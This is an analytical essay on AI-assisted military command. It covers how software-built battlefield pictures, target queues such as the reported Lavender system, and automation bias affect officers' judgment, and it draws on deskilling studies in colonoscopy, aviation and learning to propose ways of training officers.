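Supporters of these systems can point out that human staffs also build bad pictures. Sensors can detect parts of the electromagnetic spectrum that people cannot, and software can compare thousands of hours of film with years of reports. A fire captain loses some cues when he moves from the burning room to a screen, but a general could never see every enemy vehicle in person. Without AI, he would rely on a picture that tired staff assemble more slowly and with different omissions.

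Pfaff's main example shows how software could create a warning instead of removing one. A sensor network picks up a group of armoured vehicles in a valley, and to a busy analyst they look routine. A pattern-recognition model flags them as unusual because they are too spread out for a defensive position and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They tell the system to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either idea, while the model searches past reports for precedents. As more evidence arrives, the model refines its estimate of what the enemy intends.

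In the terms of the recognition-primed decision model, the software has detected a failed expectancy. Pfaff thinks that a staff without AI would have been more likely to miss or misread the anomaly, and slower to investigate it. The soldiers in his example also construct explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish between them, as experts do when a situation puzzles them.

He argues that AI changes who does which part of the thinking, and that this matters more than the time it saves. Machines take over much of the sorting and matching, so the staff "spends less time assembling the picture" and more time testing what it means and deciding how much risk to accept. The naval display trials offer some support for this, since officers who no longer had to ask one another for speeds and altitudes talked less and spotted critical aircraft earlier.

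Pfaff divides the work using a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data and computing power help to find. Identifying a type of vehicle or matching a signal to a known transmitter is a puzzle. The enemy's intentions are a mystery that more data may not resolve, and commanders must still judge those intentions themselves.

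Pfaff also does not think officers need to understand everything inside the machine. They already depend on instruments they could not explain, and they can reasonably trust these instruments because other people have calibrated them, set limits on their use and checked the results. He notes that the physicists in one large experiment at the European laboratory CERN together produced knowledge that none of them could have justified alone.

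This is a strong case for better information, but a weaker one for having machines assemble it, because assembling and interpreting are hard to separate. Whether the lorry carries launch tubes is a puzzle, while whether the enemy put them there for the drone to film is a mystery. The clue to the mystery may be a detail that a program built for the puzzle discards, such as tubes that are too clean. An officer who puts a picture together by hand comes across many such details without looking for them. If the picture arrives complete, he needs a reason to go looking.

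Pfaff writes that as people hand over more of the mental work, they may stop understanding how the system reaches its conclusions and so lose the ability to notice when its output no longer fits the situation. He cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because users stay alert to a system that often fails.

Pfaff's remedy is to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its surroundings. He proposes to measure whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it helps people form plausible explanations, and whether decisions improve as results come back. This is a better standard than the software's accuracy alone, but applying it requires knowing the results. A headquarters that seldom learns what its strikes achieved would struggle to tell whether its system really fits. Pfaff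 also accepts that a good plan may fail and that a bad one may succeed for reasons nobody understood.

An April 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. It distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about what people will do, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. Combat data are scarce, and the enemy deliberately distorts some of them. The brief suggests that traditional intelligence work can be more valuable in these conditions because analysts understand the context better.

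CSET's brief also treats fluent summaries as themselves a risk, because a language model can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Its remedies are mostly organisational. Commanders would decide when and where their staffs may use a system, and adjust its settings as conditions change. Units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. This record could supply some of the missing feedback, but only for errors that somebody notices.

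### Maven and the exercises

Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies, is the best-known AI-built picture now in military use. It combines satellite images, drone footage and other reports on one map, where staff can identify and nominate targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software find objects in drone footage. NATO bought a version in 2025.

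The most quoted result comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Pfaff, citing a 2024 study by CSET, says that AI let the corps's fire support element do with 20 people what had taken far more during the Iraq War. He watched the corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting over four years and reports that its members called the experience "fighting with data". In the Army's Ivy Sting exercises, which test a newer command network, he says the number of linked firing systems grew from one to three and the number of command nodes from one to six.

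These figures measure staff and connections, and the 1,000 targets that US Central Command claimed for the first day of its 2026 campaign against Iran measure output. None of them shows how many targets the software identified correctly, or how often an officer caught a mistake. A smaller staff may also have fewer people who might disagree. If twenty people now do the work of a much larger staff, fewer people have seen any given report in its original form, so a detail nobody flagged is more likely to be one nobody saw.

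Exercises could answer the question more directly than real operations, because the organisers know what is there. Shattuck and Miller recommend recording every stage of the chain at once: the true positions, what each sensor picked up, how each workstation was set, where officers looked and what they said to one another. With those records, the organisers could remove one cue at a known step, as the filter removed the heat in the imagined fire, and see whether experienced officers still sensed that something was wrong. They could also plant an oddity that the software flags but people usually overlook, to test the claim that AI adds warnings. Counting the targets processed would not reveal either effect.

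### Speed is different from rate

In AI-paced command, the number of decisions waiting may matter more than the time available for each one, which is the focus of the argument from speed. The fire officers usually chose in under a minute, but they made only about five notable decisions in a typical two-hour fire. Software that nominates targets can keep adding decisions to the queue indefinitely.

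The most detailed public account of such a queue is *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. It draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had direct experience of the systems. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked some 37,000 people. One officer said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

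According to these sources, the army approved this way of working about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that 90% correctly identified someone linked to Hamas. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. The sources said the errors included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

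The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement on its website, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) says that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

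Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, makes a similar point about access to the systems, though it finds that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The statement describes what the rules require, and Abraham's sources describe what they say officers did, so part of each could be true. But they contradict each other on whether software was identifying militants, and *What is Human in Judgment?* agrees with later reporting that casts doubt on the first accounts.

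If the 20-second account is accurate, the officer did exercise judgment, but only about whether the target was a man, and he would have rejected a woman. He had no grounds of his own for judging the more important question of whether the man belonged to Hamas, and he deferred to the system. His check would have missed most of the errors the sources listed, such as targeting a male police officer or a militant's brother, because it only ruled out women.

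More skill would not have helped him much at that pace. At twenty seconds a target, an officer reviews 180 targets an hour, or 360 in the two hours a typical fire lasts. If one in ten is wrong, he approves up to 18 mistaken targets an hour. He also has no time to see an expectancy fail. The officer at the plastics factory found his mistake only by giving the smoke 30 to 60 seconds to change. In that time, an officer with a queue would approve two or three more targets.

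The fire officer's decisions also concern a single building, so what he learns from one helps him with the next. The people in a queue are unrelated, so an officer may spend twenty seconds on one man and learn nothing that helps with the next.

A queue of targets can be long because people chose to lengthen it. Abraham's sources said that on days with too few targets the army lowered the score at which it would attack, and that superiors kept shouting for more. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, 100 officers would have needed about 46 such days. A large army could have done that, particularly for people it regarded as too junior to be urgent. One source who defended the practice said that nobody wanted to invest manpower and time in a junior militant, which was a decision about priorities that the enemy's tempo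 had not forced.

Software could also help restore the interval that the queue takes away. Before approving a strike on the lorry, an officer might write down what he expects to see if it is a launcher, such as soldiers returning to it at dusk or a supply truck arriving. The system could keep watching the farm while he did other work, and alert him if the evening passed with nothing but a farmer loading pipes. That would delay the strike by some hours, and the lorry might drive away.

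## Whether officers can still gain the experience that fast judgment needs

An officer who writes down what he expects to see around a rocket launcher draws on launchers he has seen before. Klein's fire officers and the intensive-care nurses had likewise learned their cues over many cases. When software makes the first reading, people still see the cases, but they see each one with the software's answer. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medicine, reviews accounts of how doctors and trainees then lose chances to repeat a task, have their errors corrected and consolidate what they have learned.

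Nobody has measured this loss in commanders. Medicine has the best figures, because a laboratory can check what a doctor found.

### Doctors who found less without the machine

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

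If AI caused the fall, about six more patients in every hundred went home with an undetected adenoma. But Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with room for other patients, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

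The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the fall. They did not have data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were rushing or had lost skill.

In the study's second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas, even with AI's help, or something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection whether or not doctors used it.

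*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures did not fall significantly, which it finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per patient. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change. If the effect is real, the doctors may still have been finding the serious growths but missing the slighter ones. Similarly, an officer used to boxes on a screen might still see a tank in the open but miss the faint track marks that lead to a hidden one.

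van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the Polish study, proposed a milder interpretation called skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills they need when the tool fails. In their reply to van de Sande and the other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

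### What happened when the machine was taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

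| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to settle the question. The margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could hide some damage.

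The two studies may both be right, because they measured different moments. The Polish doctors were working without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI has gone. That would reassure a hospital more than a ship's crew, because when an enemy jams the network, officers have to work unaided within minutes, like the Polish doctors on a day when the AI was off.

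A Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms found no decline in doctors' adenoma detection over three years. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients and reported that doctors who were good at the start kept a high detection rate without AI, while the weaker ones neither improved nor got worse. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill.

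A hospital has to weigh any loss of doctors' skill against the gain in detection while the AI is running. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) found that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 US veterans' hospital sites that received AI and fell slightly at 97 that did not. They describe the effect on doctors' own skill as undetermined.

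### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer, and Budzyń and his co-authors cite them as a precedent. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), which they cite, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Recent practice at flying by hand was a better predictor of their performance than total experience. If command works the same way, a colonel's 25 years of service would not protect a skill that he has stopped using.

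Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered most while the automation was flying did worst at these tasks.

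Both compare pilots at a single point in time, so neither shows anyone's skill declining. Still, it was the pilots' thinking that suffered in the simulator, and that is closer to an officer's work than handling the controls. Much like those pilots, a commander whose display goes blank must keep track in his head of where everything is and what should happen next.

### Learning with the answer already there

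The Polish doctors and the airline pilots already had skills to lose, but a lieutenant who joins a headquarters in 2027 may never acquire the skills that fast judgment needs. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from a European medical society, mentions "never-skilling", in which people rely on AI before they have mastered the basics.

Experiments on learners generally support the worry, with exceptions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems, let about half of them use an AI assistant that would supply the solution if asked, and then removed it without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them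 less. Those who asked did worse after the help was removed, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

The kind of AI help people get affects how well they do afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, describes an experiment in high-school mathematics where unrestricted AI raised pupils' marks in practice but lowered them afterwards. A version designed as a tutor avoided most of that loss. The paper also cites a study that found no later loss, and another in which people who checked claims with AI for several weeks got no better at judging claims on their own.

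Medical trainees may do better than this suggests. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials, in which AI helped trainees while they used it. It identifies how trainees later perform without AI as the priority for research.

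These learners were solving fractions or looking for polyps, tasks where someone can check each answer. Junior officers get much less correction. Their main chance to learn to tell a launcher from a harmless lorry comes from the dull work of going through film and reports. Systems such as Maven take over that work, so headquarters that use them need fewer juniors to do it, and a corps that runs its targeting with 20 people gives only those 20 the training.

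### Veterans who are leaving

War is the other source of experience, and American forces have been losing people with a great deal of it. In the Air Force Times report on the Pentagon's pursuit of speed, Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, warned that when the generation that fought after 2001 retires, "that judgment leaves with them". He described knowing how fast a situation can deteriorate, and how quickly "the picture you think you have and the real picture can drift apart". An officer who has experienced this has reason to doubt a display that makes the situation look clear.

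Macaskill was not sure the services could deliberately develop such instincts. John Spencer, a retired Army officer who studies urban warfare, was more hopeful, provided training puts leaders under real stress. Bailey Weis, a former Marine, thought a single hard event reveals little and that differences between people emerge with fatigue, lost sleep and repetition.

These are opinions, and the report gives no figures for how many veterans have left or how units perform without them. Most of the veterans' experience comes from fighting insurgents who had no air force and little means of jamming radios. Their sense of how people behave under fire and their distrust of reports that make a situation look clear should carry over to a war against a state. Skill at spotting signs of a roadside bomb in a village street will help much less against a swarm of drones. Losing the veterans matters, but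 keeping them all would not give the services people who can quickly recognise what is happening in a different kind of war.

### Practice without war

Training can give officers cases they do not meet in service. The most striking example is the US Navy's fighter school, Topgun, where instructors flew like enemy pilots and then reviewed each fight with the student. According to a 2001 Defense Science Board report, Navy pilots over Vietnam shot down little more than two aircraft for each one they lost before the school opened in 1969, and about twelve afterward. The Air Force, which had no such school at the time, stayed at about two. The Navy's missiles and tactics had also changed, and its later ratio is imprecise because it lost only a handful of aircraft in that period. But Topgun met the two conditions for skilled intuition, since the instructors copied the enemy's real habits and the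 student learned within hours what he had done wrong.

Few commanders get practice that good. A cheaper method is the tactical decision game, in which an officer reads a short description of a situation, has a few minutes to give orders, and must then defend them to colleagues. Officers can play dozens in the time one field exercise takes. But the only feedback is colleagues' opinions, so a group can learn to make the same mistake quickly and easily.

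Klein's company has tried to improve the feedback with its ShadowBox method. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points, where they rank the possible actions, or the information they would look for next, and write down why. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same items and why. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* says that the company rarely explains the recognition-primed decision model to trainees, preferring to exercise the underlying skills, and that it also offers a tool for practising the detection of visual cues.

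In 2016, Klein and his colleague Joseph Borders published a trial with American service members. After about half a day of practice, the trainees' rankings were roughly a quarter closer to the experts' than those of an untrained group. The result is promising for such a short course, but Klein had developed the method being tested. The trial measured agreement with experts on paper, so it does not show whether trainees would notice more or decide better in the field, or how long the gain would last. The method can pass on only what the experts know, so if none of them has faced a particular weapon, the panel's ranking is a guess.

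Cohen-Hatton and Honey ran a test closer to real work, with fire commanders. They compared ordinary command training with a course that taught commanders to ask themselves, before acting, what they were trying to achieve and what they expected to happen. They tested commanders in virtual reality, at mock incidents on a training ground, and at a house they had set on fire. In all three settings, commanders who had taken the course were more likely to make explicit plans and to anticipate what would happen next. These researchers, too, were testing their own course, and they did not show that the fires went better. But they showed that about half an hour at a real fire can be enough to tell whether a commander forms expectancies, and that a course can teach commanders to form them.

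Simulators cannot include cues that their designers do not know about. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained against generic threats, then encountered a friendly aircraft that looked like one of those threats. Training works best for rare events whose signs are understood, such as a hostile aircraft among hundreds of airliners, because an officer can see more attackers in a week of training than in a career.

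### Learning to recognise when the machine is wrong

If officers will work with AI anyway, perhaps they can become expert in the AI itself. The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) argue for this in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. An opaque system is one whose users, and often its developers, cannot trace how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Wood and Rebera argue that people can judge such a system by its behaviour, much as an animal handler reads a dog. Part of training would be "getting to know" the system, including what it does well, when it is near its limits, and which signs tend to come before a mistake. They offer no data to support the argument.

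This skill depends on the same conditions as any other intuition, and the first is that the system's errors are regular. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI system, and told them after each decision whether they had been right. People learned when to overrule the system if its errors followed a simple, consistent rule, but had more difficulty if the rule was complicated or the errors were partly random. Some military errors may be simple. For example, an officer can learn to expect the mistakes of a classifier that marks any long tube on a lorry as a launcher. The errors of a large model are often harder to describe, and an enemy who tampers with its inputs will avoid any pattern that its users already know.

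Officers also have to find out quickly when the system was wrong. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a day, one of them wrong, and a headquarters later learns the truth about one recommendation in ten. Its officers would discover about three errors a month, too few to become expert at spotting them. A more accurate system would give them even fewer, so this skill is hardest to acquire where automation bias is strongest. Crews tracking aircraft do better, because they soon learn what most aircraft are.

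Finally, the pattern has to last. A handler works with the same dog for years, but an update can replace a model overnight under the same name. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that a more accurate version can make people and AI perform worse together if it fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release would make this problem frequent. An armed force could reduce it by testing each update against the old version and telling officers which kinds of cases the update gets wrong that the old version got right.

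Exercises can also give officers the missing experience with errors. Instructors can plant fifty mistakes in a week and tell the officers about each one the same day. For the skill to carry over to real operations, the planted mistakes have to resemble those the current version of the AI system makes, so somebody has to identify those first.

### Judgment as something that runs out

Wood and Rebera also propose a rule for when to hand work to an opaque system. They treat judgment as a resource that is limited in any given period, depleted by fatigue and stress, and restored by rest. A veteran uses little of it on a decision that would take a lot from a novice. They argue that a commander should not use an opaque system by default. She should consider one only if she expects to run out of judgment before she has made all the decisions that need it, and only if simpler software or other people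 cannot take the load.

In one example, a commander watching an enemy mobilise can handle the threats she faces so far. If the enemy opens another front, she will no longer be able to judge everything properly. She might then let a system sort the surveillance reports or launch interceptors at incoming missiles, and keep the other decisions for herself.

The rule takes account of how many decisions a person has already made. An officer approving a target every 20 seconds may judge the first ten well and barely judge the two-hundredth. The comparison with a stock that runs down should not be taken too literally. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on the theory that acts of self-control drain a common reserve, and they found almost no effect. But lack of sleep and overload do impair decisions, and that is enough to support the rule.

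A harder problem is that the commander has to estimate how much judgment she has left when she may already be tired. Even rested people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should take the decision away from officers who cannot assess themselves, as they already do with subordinates in distress. But a superior in the same battle is probably tired too.

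They think that their rule also protects skill, because officers who use a system only when they must will keep practising. They imagine judgment as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who has delegated work and still has plenty of judgment left at the end of the day delegated too early. Yet a commander who ends each day close to zero has little left for an attack that night. The rule tells her to allow for upcoming tasks, but she will seldom know which nights will be quiet.

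The rule also works less well as experience becomes scarcer. Novices use more judgment on each decision, so they delegate sooner and hand over cases they needed for practice. Wood and Rebera concede a similar problem. They say that if one task always goes to the machine first because that saves the most effort, the skill behind it will decay, and they know of no sure way to prevent this.

As a partial remedy, van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and record doctors' performance with and without it separately. A headquarters could do the same in peacetime. One day a fortnight, officers would read the film and reports themselves and commit to an answer before seeing the system's. They would get through far fewer targets that day, but their commander would learn which officers could still assess targets without the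 system.
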